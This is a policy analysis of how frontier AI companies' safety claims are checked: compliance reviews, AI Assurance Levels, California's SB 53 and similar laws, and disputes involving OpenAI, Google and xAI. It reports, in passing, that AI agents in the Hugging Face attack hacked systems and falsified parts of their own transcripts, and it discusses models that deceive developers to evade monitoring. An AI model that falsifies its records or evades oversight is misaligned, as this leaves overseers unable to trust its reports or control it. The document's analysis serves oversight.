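Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of verifying AI companies' claims about losing control of their models, because the claims are too general to confirm or refute and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses, gathering evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

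Publication would let companies copy one another's safety methods, which they can rarely share in private for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join the debate about standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

In their report on the Hugging Face attack, METR's investigators described their methods in an appendix but did not release their prompts or code. Cotra believes a careful reader can still interpret the findings about as well as the investigators can. Readers of METR's November study are much less able to do this because of Anthropic's redactions.

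Brundage and colleagues are more optimistic about confidential verification. They argue that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust, because many details should stay secret and need expert interpretation. Anthropic takes the same position. The disagreement is partly about whether evidence on safety can be separated from information that helps competitors. If a company explains in detail how AI is speeding up its research, outsiders can assess the danger, but other developers can learn how to speed up their own research.

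The better approach depends on the claim. An auditor can already verify that a company finished its tests before employees used a model, and the public needs only the result. Assessing a claim that a model has no hidden goals requires scientific judgment, so a confidential verdict on it is much less useful. Compliance reviews, like the first example, are therefore closer to ready than adequacy reviews, like the second.

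### Designs for compliance reviews

Homewood and colleagues set out three versions of a voluntary compliance review that a company could commission, from the least to the most demanding.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A large accounting firm | An accounting firm and an AI evaluator | An accounting firm and experts in each field |
| What do they see? | Public documents and organization charts | Internal procedures and staff interviews as well | Daily operations and technical systems as well |
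| How do they judge? | By the framework as written | By a short list of controls | By a full list of controls |
| What does the public learn? | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| What if the company has broken its rules? | It delays nothing | It may delay some actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays some actions until it complies in key areas |
| When? | No fixed schedule | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

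A control is a specific check that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. For the invented lab that promised to test models before internal use, one control might be that a named person approves each model, and another that the system blocks access until that person has approved it. Turning a framework into controls forces someone to decide what its vague sentences require. It also creates the danger Power described, that staff will focus on what reviewers can tick.

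Under the minimalist version, reviewers would see only evidence about wording and structure, the public would learn only that a review had happened, and a bad result would have no consequences. This could do harm, because a company could still cite the review as a sign of responsibility, much as employers cited grievance procedures that judges had not examined. The minimalist version would be useful mainly as a first step for a company that has never let reviewers in.

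The comprehensive version would cover daily practice and tie findings to consequences more clearly than either embedded program does. Homewood and colleagues also cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, so the review might improve conduct before it found anything. But the company would still choose the reviewer and could withdraw a voluntary promise to delay a release.

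### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale that tells readers how much confidence an audit deserves. They call its steps AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

At AAL-1, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge the properties of a particular system. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level of existing practice and recommended it as a baseline for all frontier AI.

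AAL-2 requires evaluators to see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements, and it covers risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. METR's program at Anthropic is probably the closest to this level so far. OpenAI's assessors would find it harder to reach because each covers a narrow subject, and somebody would have to combine their findings.

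At AAL-3, auditors make even fewer assumptions and examine more of the company's systems and decisions. At AAL-4, they can rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither level was technically or organizationally feasible when the proposal appeared, and Brundage and colleagues want companies and donors to pay for research and early trials. In the Hugging Face attack, agents falsified parts of their own transcripts, which means even an honest company could hand over all its records and still mislead an auditor.

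The proposal would also require auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. It would set standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients. A separate body would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, as an American nonprofit already does for accounting firms. The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be inspected under the plan but would also gain work if companies adopted it.

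Two other parts of the plan would help with problems that the 2026 reviews encountered. Audit findings would expire once their assumptions no longer held, because a statement about a model's abilities can be out of date within weeks. Companies would also give unredacted reports to their boards and sometimes to regulators. If Anthropic had to give regulators such reports, a government expert could check the redacted evidence without exposing it to competitors.

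An assurance level measures how well an auditor knows the company, but doesn't require the company to act on what the audit finds. A developer could undergo an AAL-4 audit, learn of a serious fault and not fix it, unless its own rules or a statute required it to.

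## Laws and settlements that require self-reports or audits

Three American states have turned parts of voluntary self-review into legal duties, and the European Union has done something similar through a code of practice. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the only one of the three state laws already in force, so most of the evidence on enforcement comes from California.

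### Duties to publish, to comply and to be audited

Requiring a developer to publish its promises lets outsiders read them, requiring it to comply makes breaking them illegal, and requiring an audit has someone else check whether it keeps them. The main duties in the three state laws apply to the same companies, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power.

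| Instrument | What the developer must publish or report | Must it follow its own framework? | Outside checks | Who enforces | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | Framework, a report with each new model, critical incidents within 15 days | Yes | None required | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, but the framework must go into detail, and the incident deadline is 72 hours | Yes | None required | Attorney general, with a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
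| Illinois's SB 315, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 | Much the same as California, but with a 72-hour incident deadline and a published audit report | Yes | Annual audit of compliance | Attorney general, with the emergency management agency | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Safety chapter of the EU code of practice, from August 2025 | Framework and model reports to the European AI Office, with summaries published where needed | Yes, and it must review its own adherence | Independent evaluators test models, with exceptions | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the underlying AI Act |

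*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires a developer's published framework to cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, the use of outside evaluators and the risks of using models internally. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of material they removed and keep the unredacted version for five years.

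Some of the most useful information stays private. Developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and the state's public records law does not cover these summaries. Developers send them every three months by default but can choose another reasonable schedule. In New York, the new state office has to agree to any other schedule, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

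*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, reproduced by Public.Law, sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a Californian developer that breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty. For a company with annual sales of $20 billion, the maximum equals about 26 minutes of revenue. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million. Publicity and legal costs may deter an American developer more than the penalty does.

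Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have technical expertise and access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted documents. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Because the Act also prohibits developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, the audit covers those too. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report.

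Under the Illinois act, a developer chooses and pays its own auditor, as industrial plants in Gujarat did before a reform made their audits more accurate. The act bars payment that depends on the result, and bars an auditor if either party has a financial interest in the other. It does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a partnership as large as Anthropic's with Accenture would disqualify an auditor. Developers may forbid auditors to copy documents, and the state is entitled only to a redacted report. Engineers in Gujarat repeated a sample of the auditors' work, but nobody does this in Illinois.

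New York and California both considered requiring audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a version of the RAISE Act that required an annual independent audit. The final version does not require one. The governor signed it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An early California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 mentions an audit requirement that would not have started until 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow.

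The European code is closer to a compulsory self-review. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the AI Act's duties apply to developers whether or not they sign. A signatory must define measurable levels of risk and decide in advance which are acceptable. At least once a year, it must also conduct its own assessment of whether its framework is adequate and whether it has complied, including any lapses and the reasons for them. It can do without outside evaluators if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026.

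### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework required such models to have safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

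OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report that accompanied the model. It also said, based on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no long-range autonomy.

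The Midas Project disputed both parts of this answer. It argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, read the relevant documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. OpenAI acknowledges it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy.

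Even if OpenAI's reading of its framework is right, whether it complied depends on a judgment its own staff made using tests the company considers imperfect. An outsider such as a court could more easily settle the dispute over wording by reading the framework. SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, so an honest misreading could help OpenAI defend what it said about its compliance, but the exception does not cover the separate duty to follow the framework.

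The safety report also raises the legal question of whether OpenAI explained its framework or changed it. OpenAI had nothing further to publish if it only explained what the framework had always meant. But if it narrowed the requirement, it may have materially changed the framework, and would then have had to publish a new version with a justification. Without this rule, a developer could amend its promises one model at a time, in documents that few people compare with the original.

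As of early December, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had not publicly acted on the allegation. A representative told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The lack of public action could mean that the office had found no violation, was still investigating or had never opened a case. The office was also new to this work. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), published a week after the allegation became public, reported that Bonta was still building an AI accountability program.

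The Midas Project has also questioned Google's conduct that month. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said the new mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and that additional evaluations had confirmed it was safe. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

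That is an inference, and Google may have been right about its own model. But SB 53 makes such cases hard to judge. A developer must publish a report when it releases a "substantially modified" model, and it describes in its own framework how it decides whether a change is large enough, so it has considerable control over when it must report.

### An attack that the reporting rules did not cover

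The July attack on Hugging Face showed a different weakness in SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack voluntarily.

The gap comes from the definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require death, injury or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Agents that faked parts of their own records arguably came close to this. A developer deciding whether to report itself would probably read this category narrowly.

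New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would not have helped. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, including attempts to get past another company's security. The request was a change of position, since OpenAI had not supported SB 53 until the governor signed it. OpenAI had also already started this kind of monitoring, so the change would have required competitors to take on work it was already doing.

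California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it kept such tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims.

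*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its first page, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute. But the older laws reach conduct that SB 53 may not, because a nuisance claim does not depend on SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

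The suit may also affect how candid other companies are in their self-reviews. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack, and OpenAI had listed several such signs in its August report. If the court relies on those admissions, lawyers at other companies will have a stronger argument for keeping such reports short. But the state also relies on OpenAI's earlier assurances, so a company that exaggerates its precautions takes a legal risk too.

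### OpenAI's agreement with California

California Attorney General Bonta already had an agreement with OpenAI. In October 2025 the company needed his consent, and that of Delaware's attorney general, to reorganize as a public benefit corporation. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes the result as concessions to protect charitable assets, prioritize safety and keep OpenAI in California.

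The conditions kept OpenAI's nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the business. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee kept the power to stop a release, and the agreement requires the foundation to give the committee enough staff and resources. On safety questions, the business's directors must consider the company's mission and not investors' profits. The foundation had a year to add a director who was not on the business's board.

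It met that last condition in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, several weeks before the deadline. That brought the number of foundation directors who are not on the business's board to two out of 11. Two bank executives who joined in July sit on both boards.

These facts come from the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published on the agreement's first anniversary. It appears to be the work of EyesOnOpenAI, which Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes as a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations. The coalition had asked Bonta in May to revisit the agreement, so it had already decided that the agreement was inadequate before the report card made the case for changing it.

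The report card is most reliable about OpenAI's board, because anyone can check the directors' names. It acknowledges that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but criticizes the company for doing no more. This is really an objection to the agreement, which allowed nine of the 11 directors to serve on both boards.

Its evidence on safety is weaker. It states as fact that OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team, which OpenAI denies. It also places the reported dissolution just before the Hugging Face attack, but the Financial Times dated it to weeks afterwards. It suggests that the safety committee lacks resources, citing a coalition that raised the concern in November 2025. The concern may be justified, but the agreement was then only a month old, which was too soon to show how the committee would work under the new terms.

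OpenAI could therefore satisfy the most specific condition with one appointment, while the condition most relevant to daily practice remains hard to check. Bonta's office is better placed than other outsiders to ask about the committee's staff and records. The office is now suing the foundation as well as the business, so it evidently does not treat the agreement as settling whether OpenAI is safe.

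### Whether the laws reward vague frameworks

A company that must follow its own framework has a reason to promise less. Suppose a careful developer makes 20 firm promises and keeps each one in 95 percent of years, independently of the others. It will break at least one in about 64 percent of years (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). If it turns 15 of them into statements about what it "may consider", the share falls to about 23 percent (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23), so it looks much more compliant without having changed its conduct.

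xAI's experience shows why a company might prefer vague language. Gallagher reports that its August 2025 framework ruled out releasing any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a particular test. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. Outsiders noticed because xAI had published a number. SB 53 was not yet in force, but the same release a few months later could have exposed the company to a penalty, whereas a promise to "take honesty seriously" would not have.

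Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to meet the law's requirements instead of using its more detailed voluntary policy. According to Gallagher, the new framework defines levels of risk but does not commit Anthropic to specific safeguards at each level, so a clean compliance audit would provide little information about safety.

This shows that Anthropic limited its legal obligations, but it is uncertain whether the law also weakened its voluntary policy. The company dropped its pledge to pause soon after the law took effect but gave other reasons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had loosened their frameworks before the law applied to them.

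There is also some evidence against the effect. OpenAI kept its specific threshold for critical cybersecurity risk after SB 53 took effect, and slowed its work on Astra because of that threshold. Voluntary promises also carry some legal risk. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially misleading statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk, so a company that advertised strict voluntary rules and secretly ignored them could be in breach.

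Companies can also leave a precise rule in place but measure themselves against it leniently. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous abilities. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. A legal penalty would add to this pressure and more precise wording would not reduce it, so an outside evaluator would have to repeat the measurement.

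New York's law may do more than any other state's to discourage vagueness. It requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas California and Illinois ask only how it "approaches" them. The new office can also issue rules. Gallagher would go further and have an independent body write the standards, as one does for American accounting. Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Gallagher cites, sees an advantage in SB 53 being less prescriptive, because he thinks the technology is changing too fast for officials to define the best practices. Both concerns are reasonable, but how much each matters depends on the rule, since a deadline for finishing tests will not go out of date as quickly as a list of which tests to run.

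### What the first results can show

SB 53 has changed developers' documents, since OpenAI and Anthropic wrote frameworks for it and developers must now explain material revisions. It is much less certain whether the law has changed how engineers work, because no agency routinely inspects developers under it and the summaries on internal use are confidential. American factories were more likely to keep policing themselves where regulators watched them closely.

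Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report annually on critical safety incidents, giving only anonymized totals. Readers could learn little from a report of no incidents, because the Hugging Face attack apparently would not have counted as one. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

Researchers will also struggle to find a comparison group. The same few developers fall under all three state laws, and developers below the revenue threshold differ from them in many ways besides regulation. The staggered dates help little, because a developer that changes its practice for California will probably not keep the old practice for New York.

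The first Illinois audits, in 2028, will be a better test. By then, each covered developer will have described its own compliance in California for two years. If auditors find breaches that a company had not reported, readers will know how far to trust its self-reports. A clean audit will be harder to interpret unless the published version includes which promises the auditor tested and what evidence would have counted as a breach.
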